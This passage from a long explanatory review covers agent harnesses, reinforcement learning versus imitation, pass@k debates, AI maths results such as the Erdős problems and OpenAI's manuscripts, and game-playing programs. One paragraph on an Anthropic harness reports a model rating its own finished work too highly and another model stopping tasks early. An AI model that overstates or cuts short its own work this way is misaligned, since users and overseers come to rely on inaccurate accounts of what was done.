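The comparison was very uneven, though. SFT went through 1.2 million examples three times, while 30 steps of RL amounted to about 31,000 attempts. A strong language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the examples, so the student learned from people only indirectly. Examples improved this model more quickly on this budget, but the experiment doesn't establish when demonstrations should come before RL in general.

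### Many fresh starts or one long attempt

GenCorrect prompts the model to build on feedback, but a cheaper option is to ask the same question repeatedly. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compares repeated independent attempts with SWE-agent, a harness that lets a model write, run and debug code in a terminal. The comparison used 216 Codeforces problems published after the tested models were released, and each method was limited to two dollars or 50 model calls per problem.

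Independent attempts solved more problems than SWE-agent, both at every level of spending and for the same number of calls. The agent still solved fewer problems when its budget was split among three shorter runs.

Dong and Shigida derive a simple way to compare methods that someone can retry. If one attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, the best method for a large budget is the one with the highest value of

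−ln(1 − *p*) / *c*

Suppose one call costs 5 cents and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, while an agent run costs a dollar and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The values are about 2.1 for the call and 0.9 for the agent. A dollar buys 20 calls, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The calls are therefore the better purchase, even though the agent is far more likely to succeed on a single attempt.

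Long runs get expensive because each new call includes the history of earlier ones. In the case Dong and Shigida measured, the cost grew nearly in proportion to the square of the number of calls. A long run can also get stuck on a bad idea, which a fresh start would abandon at no extra cost. When a language model sorted the agents' failures, the most common problem was an algorithm that was too slow, and another was making small changes to an approach that could never work.

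This result complicates the claim that models should direct themselves. SWE-agent, which let the model choose its own steps, did worse than a rigid and very simple rule that people had chosen. But the contest judge confirmed whenever an answer was right, so the sampler never had to choose between plausible programs, and outside contests there is often no such judge. The study also tested only one agent harness, which was made for software repair, and Dong and Shigida acknowledge that one better suited to contests might do better.

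GenCorrect is not really a counterexample, because it writes up to 200 new programs in every round, which keeps much of the benefit of fresh starts, and it gets its feedback from the official judge. Nobody has compared it with independent attempts using the same amount of compute.

### One model, two harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's makers published two scores for it, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

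The model was the same, but the harness was not. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each level of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
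|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher using the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than using the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Neither harness includes instructions on how to play the games, so the gap mostly measures the effect of memory rather than the value of a taught strategy. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the memory problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised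 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

OpenAI trains and deploys its models with both features. It has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible and consistent with ARC Prize's own results for Astra. Writing notes for oneself is also a procedure that people designed, and it seems not to have suited the way these models had learned to work.

The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness, with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

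Harnesses can also contain strategies for the games themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that one handcrafted harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness. The official leaderboard excludes harnesses like this because scores achieved with them would partly measure their designers' skill.

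### Overtaken or rebuilt?

Some parts of these procedures do become unnecessary, but so far people have kept finding uses for new ones. An engineer at Anthropic described removing parts of a harness for building complete software applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it estimated that it was running out of context, the text it can take in at once. The harness therefore periodically cleared the context and gave a summary to a fresh copy of the model. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so the engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed a rule that divided the work into short stages.

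The engineer kept two other parts. One expanded the user's request into a full plan, because without it the model attempted too little. The other used a separate copy of the model to test the finished application, because the model rated its own work too highly. But the tester was worth its cost only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone. The engineer first tried cutting the harness back all at once, but performance fell and the engineer couldn't tell which parts had mattered. After that, the engineer removed one part at a time. The engineer concluded that as models improve, the range of useful harnesses shifts rather than shrinks. This is one person's judgement from a handful of expensive runs, but it fits the olympiad results, where one system dropped test generators and another brought them back.

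Some decisions have moved from the harness to the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 filter the output of its own tools raised its accuracy on a web-browsing benchmark from 45.3 to 61.6 per cent. But in *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, changing the harness could still affect scores about as much as changing the model. With one lightweight harness, GPT-5.4 scored 0.50 while three other models fell to between 0.21 and 0.27.

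If each new model needs a new harness, perhaps the model could write it. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 without human guidance, try them on five practice games and revise them twice. They tested each version on 20 other games. Across 27 attempts, the two revisions raised the average score on those games by only 2.80 points (95 per cent interval −1.44 to 7.35), compared with 8.42 points on the practice games, so much of the apparent improvement didn't carry over.

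The harnesses that Claude Opus 5 built for itself averaged 39.95 after revision. With a harness developed under human direction, the same model at the same setting scored 100 on every public game. Lehmann and Vahdati warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the value of human direction. The human-directed harness kept a full record of play and called the model hundreds of times per game, while Opus 5's own harnesses called it only 14 to 18 times. The human team had also used all the public games when choosing its design. The harnesses that GPT-6 Astra built for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6.

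The models could have kept the previous version of a harness at either revision, but they changed the code all 54 times. One revision replaced a continuing chain of model responses with separate calls and a limited memory, and the score fell by half. Keeping whichever version did best on the practice games would have raised the average gain from 2.80 to 4.53 points, though Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule only after seeing the results.

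## Can a model trained on human text find strategies people did not write?

Every language model first learns to imitate human text. When developers then train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, its scores rise, often by a lot. The model may have learned to do something it couldn't do before, or training may only have made it more likely to use a good strategy that it already had but seldom used.

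### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran the best-known early test in January 2025. It trained a base model with reinforcement learning to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that R1-Zero averaged 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics contest for school students. DeepSeek-R1, a sister model that started from some worked examples, scored 79.8 per cent, so R1-Zero lost little on this contest by starting without them. However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and the same training method worked poorly on a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues,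 2025) suggests that the smaller model's reasoning was too often unsound at the start for training to build on.

R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, although nobody had asked for longer answers. The model may not have discovered careful reasoning by itself, because a base model trains on a great many worked solutions written by people, including ones where they notice a mistake and start again. We can't tell from R1-Zero's score which of its habits came from those solutions.

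### Giving both models more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with the models they started from. They let each model attempt every problem *k* times and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The share of problems solved this way is called *pass@k*. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

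1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@*k* at large *k* also counts problems the model solves only rarely. If RL had taught a model to solve new kinds of problem, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts the base model gets.

The trained models did better when each model had a single attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened with several families of models, in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. On Minerva, a test with many physics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

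A trained model's answers vary less, which might explain why extra attempts help it less. Yue and colleagues made its sampling more random to match the variety of the base model's answers, but it still fell behind. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, as one would expect if the base model could already have written them. That test is weak evidence because it used only two problems. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could, which is stronger evidence.

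Yue and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written, and it clearly outperformed its base model at both small and large *k*. In this comparison, imitating a teacher widened the range of problems a model could solve, but RL did not. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned partly by RL, starting from a much larger base model. A student can evidently learn strategies it lacked from a teacher, but the experiment doesn't show how the teacher learned them.

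### How a model can gain and lose at the same time

Suppose a model has two strategies. Strategy A solves 80 per cent of problems and never solves the rest, while strategy B solves only the other 20 per cent. If the model uses A on a share *a* of its attempts, then

pass@k = 0.8 × [1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*] + 0.2 × [1 − *a*^*k*]

Before training, the model uses strategy A on half of its attempts and the other strategy on the rest. A works on more problems, so RL rewards it more often, and the model ends up using it on 99 per cent of attempts.

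| Attempts per problem | Even split | 99% strategy A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The trained model is much better for someone who will read only one answer, but someone who can make ten attempts and check them automatically will do better with the original, which overtakes the trained model at the third attempt. Both models have the same strategies, but training has made B so rare that a problem that needs it now takes 100 attempts on average instead of two.

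### Liu's theorem

In October 2026 Liu published a theorem that covers cases like this one. He treats RL as the update formula given earlier and assumes that each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves. Because the strategies' probabilities add up to one, one strategy can become more likely only if another becomes less likely, and the model then does worse on the problems that only the less likely strategy solves. So every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

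This loss alone doesn't guarantee that the base model overtakes the trained one, so Liu also assumes that the base model's hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success rates. Training makes all of those strategies rarer, so the base model must come out ahead given enough attempts. In the worked case, the problems that need B fit this description.

If the assumptions fail, RL may cause no loss. Liu gives an example with the success rates of three strategies, each of which is best at one problem.

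| | Strategy X | Strategy Y | Strategy Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Problem 2 | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Problem 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A model that uses X on 60 per cent of attempts and Y on 40 per cent solves the three problems at rates of 96, 94 and 50 per cent. If it switches entirely to Z, the rates become 96, 96 and 100 per cent. The average rises by about 17 points and no rate falls, because Z is nearly as good as the specialists at their own problems. If the assumption about the hardest problems is the only one that fails, some problem still becomes harder to solve, but the base model does not necessarily overtake the trained model.

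Liu, the sole author of this preprint, trained no language model to test the theorem but looked at published results for one 7-billion-parameter model. On one set of mathematics problems, the trained version led by 14.9 points at one attempt and 3.0 points at 64, but trailed by 0.8 points at 256 attempts. On another set, it was still ahead at 256. Liu describes these results as corroboration, not proof.

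A bigger limitation is that he fixes both the list of strategies and each strategy's success rate on each problem, so training in his model can't improve a strategy or combine two. He concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but he nearly assumed this at the start.

### Old skills in new combinations

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on combining skills, which Liu's model leaves out. Researchers built tasks from skills that a base model already had, but withheld the combinations. The base model learned the combinations through RL, and they transferred to other tasks. On this view, whether RL creates abilities depends on what each base model can already do, so there may be no general answer.

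It is also hard to say when an ability counts as new. Suppose a solution takes five skills in the right order, and the base model picks the right one a tenth of the time at each step. It finds the solution once in 100,000 attempts on average, so it has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the model finds the solution routinely after RL, most people would probably say it had learned something.

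*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which training expands a model's capability only if the trained model solves some problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Solving the same problems more reliably counts as a gain in efficiency. But a language model gives some probability to every possible next word, so unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely words, it would write a proof of any provable theorem with enough attempts. By this standard, RL could hardly ever expand a model's capability, and AlphaGo Zero would have discovered nothing, since its untrained network could have played any legal game by chance.

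Yue and colleagues concede that random typing would eventually succeed, but point out that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical for researchers to run. Success within a practical number of attempts seems a more useful standard than eventual success, though that number will rise as computation gets cheaper.

### Lucky guesses

A base model's rare success may be a lucky guess rather than the result of a strategy. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model that can rule out implausible answers would do better without solving the problem.

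Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. They couldn't check that many solutions by hand, so they had a small language model check each one several times. By this stricter count, the RL-trained model outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is better evidence because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The gains were less clear on two easier tests, and there were none on Minerva, whose questions and answers differ a good deal from the training problems.

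Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves, looking at the hardest problems each model had solved.

| Test | Base model: problems with at least one sound solution | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case | 4 of 6 |

These numbers are small, but people produced them. The language model that judged for Wen and colleagues makes mistakes, as they acknowledge, and it had learned from an RL-trained model, so it might favour reasoning in that style. The objection also fits programming poorly, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck, yet Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook RL-trained ones there too. Lucky guesses probably account for part of the base models' advantage on AIME and much less of it elsewhere.

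Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, it earns more reward on average, and training gradually makes it more common. This process is slow. Even when the model in their training run was answering most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial share of its correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

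### Longer and larger training runs

Some researchers think the early experiments stopped too soon. The main example is ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (a different Liu), which trained for much longer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that the model's abilities kept expanding on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems but plateaued on others. Wen and colleagues add that the ProRL team saw new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. ProRL is therefore a counterexample to the claim that RL never expands what a model can solve, but it doesn't show that longer training always will.

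Tang and colleagues did something similar on a much larger scale. They trained a trillion-parameter model by RL, again without worked examples from people, and tracked pass@1024 during early training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while the model kept getting more reliable. They call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening" and suggest that both sides of the dispute have been describing parts of one process. Part of the early rise could come from the model learning to finish a solution properly, since base models often write answers in an unusable form.

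Size made a large difference. After 3,600 training steps, the trillion-parameter model scored 89.1 per cent on AIME 2024. A model about a tenth as large, trained the same way, reached only 71.7 per cent after 5,200 steps. The larger model also learned to check its own work and to try several approaches to the same problem, much as o3 learned to check its programs. People have long done both, so these habits were at most new to the system. Tang and colleagues present these results as a case of the bitter lesson, in which hand-designed techniques become redundant, but they designed a four-phase training pipeline, chose problems of increasing difficulty, and rewarded a particular answer format.

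The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may also depend on the training method. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that ordinary RL gradually suppresses rare uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. When an attempt fails, training makes every word in it less likely, including a "wait" that was a reasonable step.

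Rewarding randomness in general made matters worse, because it also encouraged irrelevant words. Huang and colleagues instead ignored any word with less than 2 per cent of the probability of the most likely next word, and protected the remaining rare words when they occurred in failed attempts. A 32-billion-parameter model trained stably this way for 3,000 steps, whereas training with several other methods for preserving variety had collapsed. But they mainly report average accuracy, which doesn't show whether the model could solve problems that its base model never would.

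*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a little guidance from a teacher model produced occasional successes on selected problems where every attempt had failed. RL could then make those successes more common, which raised pass@256 more consistently than RL alone. In this case at least, some teaching helped a model get beyond its starting range.

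### AlphaEvolve and the role of search

Pass@k experiments test what training adds to a base model. Researchers can also check whether finished systems produce anything that no one had written before. These systems usually combine a language model with a great deal of search, so a discovery shows what the combination can do but doesn't isolate RL's contribution.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, relies on search more explicitly than most systems. People supply a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any version of it. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. This process is close to Sutton's three-step account of discovery.

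AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to 4-by-4 matrices, treated as 2-by-2 matrices of smaller blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Anyone can check it by expanding the formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication, so nobody has to trust the language model. But people had to find a problem in which a program could score partial progress, and many interesting questions can't be scored that way.

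### Open problems from Paul Erdős

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and AI companies have used the unsolved ones to show what their models can do. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers in which people had already solved the problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant that he didn't know of a solution.

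Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more careful test from September 2026. Bloom chose 68 problems he considered difficult and important from 652 that were still open. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search an offline collection of mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

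The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a separate program checked whether each proof was valid and proved exactly the statement Epoch had set. A person still has to check that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Most of the statements came from Google DeepMind's library of formal problems. Epoch produced the rest with AI, and Bloom later reviewed them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

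Lean also helped during the search, since a model could test parts of a proof and revise them until the proof succeeded or the budget ran out. But writing a proof in Lean adds a lot of work. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Some of the 66 failures may therefore reflect the difficulty of formalising a proof.

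Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

For some problems, a single attempt was a poor guide to what the model could do, which is the reason to measure pass@k. Epoch tested only finished models, so these results don't show whether Astra's base model would have found the same proofs with enough attempts.

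The models almost certainly did not copy these solutions, because nobody knew a proof of any of the 68 in August 2026, and the training data of every model Epoch has tested ends by June. A new proof may still consist entirely of familiar techniques. Quanta Magazine describes a stronger example from before August 2026, an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

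By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from one source or another. Many came from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into "families" of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company took advice from an independent group of mathematicians on how to release them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings.

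OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 families. The company chose which results were significant enough to publish, so the ratio of about 9 per cent isn't a success rate. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used on average about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A few results, including one on the Riemann zeta function, did not come from that procedure. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the strategy people supplied.

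About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Human readers had to check the rest. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician says he found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

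A Lean proof may also differ from the paper published with it. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal model had shown that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two different proofs.

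The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Information Age reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A proof checker can't settle this, because it only tests whether a proof is valid.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, and a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast algorithms can be. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026), both have Lean versions, and three specialists from the University of California, San Diego and MIT will lead the review of the disproof. OpenAI withheld the third result, a 1,147-page proof about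 the mathematical foundations of particle physics. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

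## When does teaching a strategy help?

*AdaReasoner* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models trained with and without human-designed solution outlines before reinforcement learning. The outlines raised the final score by more than 20 points on some tasks and lowered it by about four to six points on others.

The two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, could read images and call tools, such as ones that find an object in a picture or crop it. For each kind of task, people designed an outline of a good solution. Software ran the outline's tool calls on real examples, and another language model wrote the reasoning that connected the steps. Some of the resulting training examples included a mistake and its correction, or a tool that failed. Some copies of the models were trained on these examples with SFT and then with RL, while others were trained with RL alone.

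| Task | 7B, RL alone | 7B, outlines then RL | 3B, RL alone | 3B, outlines then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial planning | 73.18 | 97.64 | 35.09 | 94.73 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 72.30 | 96.60 | 43.00 | 94.80 |
| Questions about screenshots (GUIChat) | 92.52 | 88.57 | 89.60 | 85.45 |
| Choosing actions on web pages (WebMMU) | 88.62 | 82.32 | 72.15 | 81.71 |

The planning task uses a map of a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The model must either find a safe path or judge whether a given path is safe. With RL alone, the 7B model scored 88.17 at finding paths but only 55.20 at judging them, where guessing would get about 50. With outlines it scored 96.33 and 99.20, so about four fifths of the overall gain came from judging paths. In the outline for judging, the model draws the path on the picture and checks whether the line crosses a hole. The model probably had trouble finding this method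 through RL alone because guessing yes or no already earns the reward half the time.

The outlines didn't prevent the model from learning a better method. The steps in the outline for finding paths were to locate the start, the goal and the holes, work out a route in words, and draw the route as a check. They didn't include A\*, a standard pathfinding algorithm that the researchers added as a tool only during RL. People wrote both the outlines and A\*, but the model learned when to use A\*. It came to call A\* at least once per problem when it had to find a path, and nearly stopped calling it when it had to judge one. Its pathfinding score was 96.33 with the tool and 44.83 without it.

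### How well the explanation fits

In an appendix, Song and colleagues attribute the results to the type of task. Planning and jigsaw puzzles have a recognisable best solution that a model is unlikely to find by itself, so starting with examples gives it a decisive advantage. For questions about screens and web pages, even the designers don't know the best sequence of tools. The outline they teach is therefore likely to be mediocre, and a model that has learned it explores less during RL.

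The table supports the claim about structured tasks well, since the gains are large for both tasks and both models. The evidence for the claim about open-ended tasks is weaker. On WebMMU, the outlines hurt the 7B model but helped the 3B model by almost 10 points. Both models had the same task and outlines, so the task's open-endedness can't explain the difference. Perhaps the smaller model would not have found even a mediocre method in the training it had, while the larger one could find something better. But outlines lowered the smaller model's GUIChat score, so this isn't the whole explanation.

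Poor examples may also have caused some of the harm. The team had only 1,139 examples for the interface tasks, all drawn from questions that a much larger model had answered wrongly. A language model wrote the tool steps after seeing the correct answers. Training on these examples without RL lowered the 7B model's WebMMU score from 67.48 to 64.63 and the 3B model's from 55.89 to 44.72. Better examples might have helped. The paper also gives only one score per setting, with no margin of error, and a language model graded the interface answers, so differences of four to six points are weak evidence.

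### Training with weak rewards

Teaching can matter more when the reward is unreliable or there are few problems to practise on. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested RL in three such conditions. In the first, the model had only eight training problems. In the second, the answer key was wrong for 70 per cent of the training problems. In the third, there was no answer key, and the model earned reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

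The researchers used Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta with 3 billion parameters. Before RL, they fine-tuned copies of it on the same 43,500 mathematics problems. They trained some copies on long, explicit reasoning for each problem and others on only the final solution. Some copies had also been trained on 52 billion extra tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text.

With eight problems or majority voting, only the copies that had seen the reasoning improved substantially. With the corrupted key, the model needed both the reasoning examples and the extra mathematical text. The copies that had both did best in all three conditions. This model therefore needed worked reasoning to learn much from weak rewards, but worked reasoning alone wasn't always enough.

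The standard instruction-tuned Llama, which had neither, learned quickly in the wrong way. When it trained on eight problems, its reward came close to its maximum after 55 steps, and its score on a separate mathematics test rose by 10.8 points. A model half its size from Alibaba's Qwen family, which had trained on far more mathematics, took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them, which suggests that it was memorising the answers. Fine-tuning on explicit reasoning made sound reasoning more common and let the model keep improving for longer. (A language model judged the soundness of the reasoning.)

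The Qwen model didn't need the reasoning examples to learn from eight problems. It seems to have already had what the examples gave Llama, so the examples were necessary for Llama, not for RL in general.

### StarCraft and NetHack

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did better than its human-taught predecessors, but the company found that learning without human games hardly worked in StarCraft II. Players in StarCraft run an economy and command hundreds of units in real time, without seeing everything their opponent does. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

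They also explain why random exploration fails. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly when it first builds them, and will lose more often. To learn that aircraft are worthwhile, it would have to build them and fly them well over thousands of steps, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

The researchers tested several ways of using human games in a simplified setting with one map, one pairing of factions and limited training. They measured performance in Elo, setting a program that never acts at zero.

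| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy | 1400 |
| The same, with summaries of human strategies as well | 1540 |

The program without human games did worse than the easiest opponent built into the game, which scored 418. More computation might have closed some of the gap, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

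Training AlphaStar with RL after it had learned to imitate human play added only 84 points to imitation alone. Adding a penalty for drifting from human play gained another 380, enough for an expected score of about 90 per cent against the version without it. This is surprising, since such a penalty can also keep a learner on a worse strategy. Vinyals and colleagues argue that staying near human play kept many different strategies in use during training. The imitation policy had learned from many games by different players, so staying near it preserved much more variety than copying one expert would have. Summaries of human strategies, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings, had a similar purpose. In some training games AlphaStar received one and earned extra reward for following it, and in others it could choose its own strategy.

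On the official game server, the version trained only by imitation ranked above 84 per cent of players, and the final version ranked above 99.8 per cent. The final version evidently surpassed most of the people it had copied. These results can't show whether the penalty also kept it from playing even better.

Hand-coded strategy had an even greater advantage in NetHack, a dungeon game with many rules and objects. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* reports that hand-coded programs beat those trained by deep RL by a large margin, though none came close to winning the game. According to *LuckyMera* (2023), the contest winner, AutoAscend, chooses by priority among high-level strategies that each cover one kind of behaviour. An older hand-coded program, BotHack, had won the game, but mostly through an exploit that later versions of NetHack removed.

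In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) report that the hand-coded programs' median score was more than four times that of the neural ones. They modified AutoAscend to record which strategy it was using at each moment, then trained neural networks on the records. Their best agents' median score was 127 per cent higher than that of earlier neural agents when they learned only from recorded games, and 25 per cent higher when they could also play. They still couldn't match AutoAscend, and training at a larger scale was not enough to close the gap.

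The contest shows that people could write down much of what they knew about NetHack, and that the learning methods of the time could not find an equally good substitute. But it compared whole programs by different teams, so it doesn't isolate the value of hand-coded rules the way AlphaStar's experiment isolates the value of human games. It also doesn't show how well the best possible learned strategy would do.

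### How much Go knowledge saves

Programs can learn Go from scratch, so teaching can only reduce the computation they need. Wu (2019) measured such a reduction in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* with KataGo, a program that starts from random play and uses no human games. KataGo surpassed Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 graphics processors, or 1.4 processor-years, compared with about 74 for ELF OpenGo.

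Much of this saving came from general improvements to self-play. Each game provides only one result to learn from, so playing more games helps, but the network also needs some deep searches to learn good moves. KataGo searched deeply on a quarter of its moves and briefly on the rest, which let it finish more games without losing many good examples.

KataGo also learned to predict who would own each point on the board at the end of a game. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, it can't locate the problem from the result alone, but it can from the final ownership of each point. Training on ownership uses knowledge of how Go is scored, but not of how to play it. Wu suggests that predicting the parts of a result could help in other tasks too.

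The program also received some facts about the position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes one of these inputs, which marks stones that a player could capture in a ladder, the tactic that AlphaGo Zero learned late. When Wu removed the Go-specific inputs and shortcuts, training took 1.55 times as long. Wu measured this ratio in shorter runs, which still reached roughly professional strength. If it held for the main run, that run would have taken about 29 days instead of 19.

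Someone with a few dozen processors would probably want to use the inputs to save those ten days, but a company with thousands could do without them, as DeepMind did.

### Rare rewards and expensive trials

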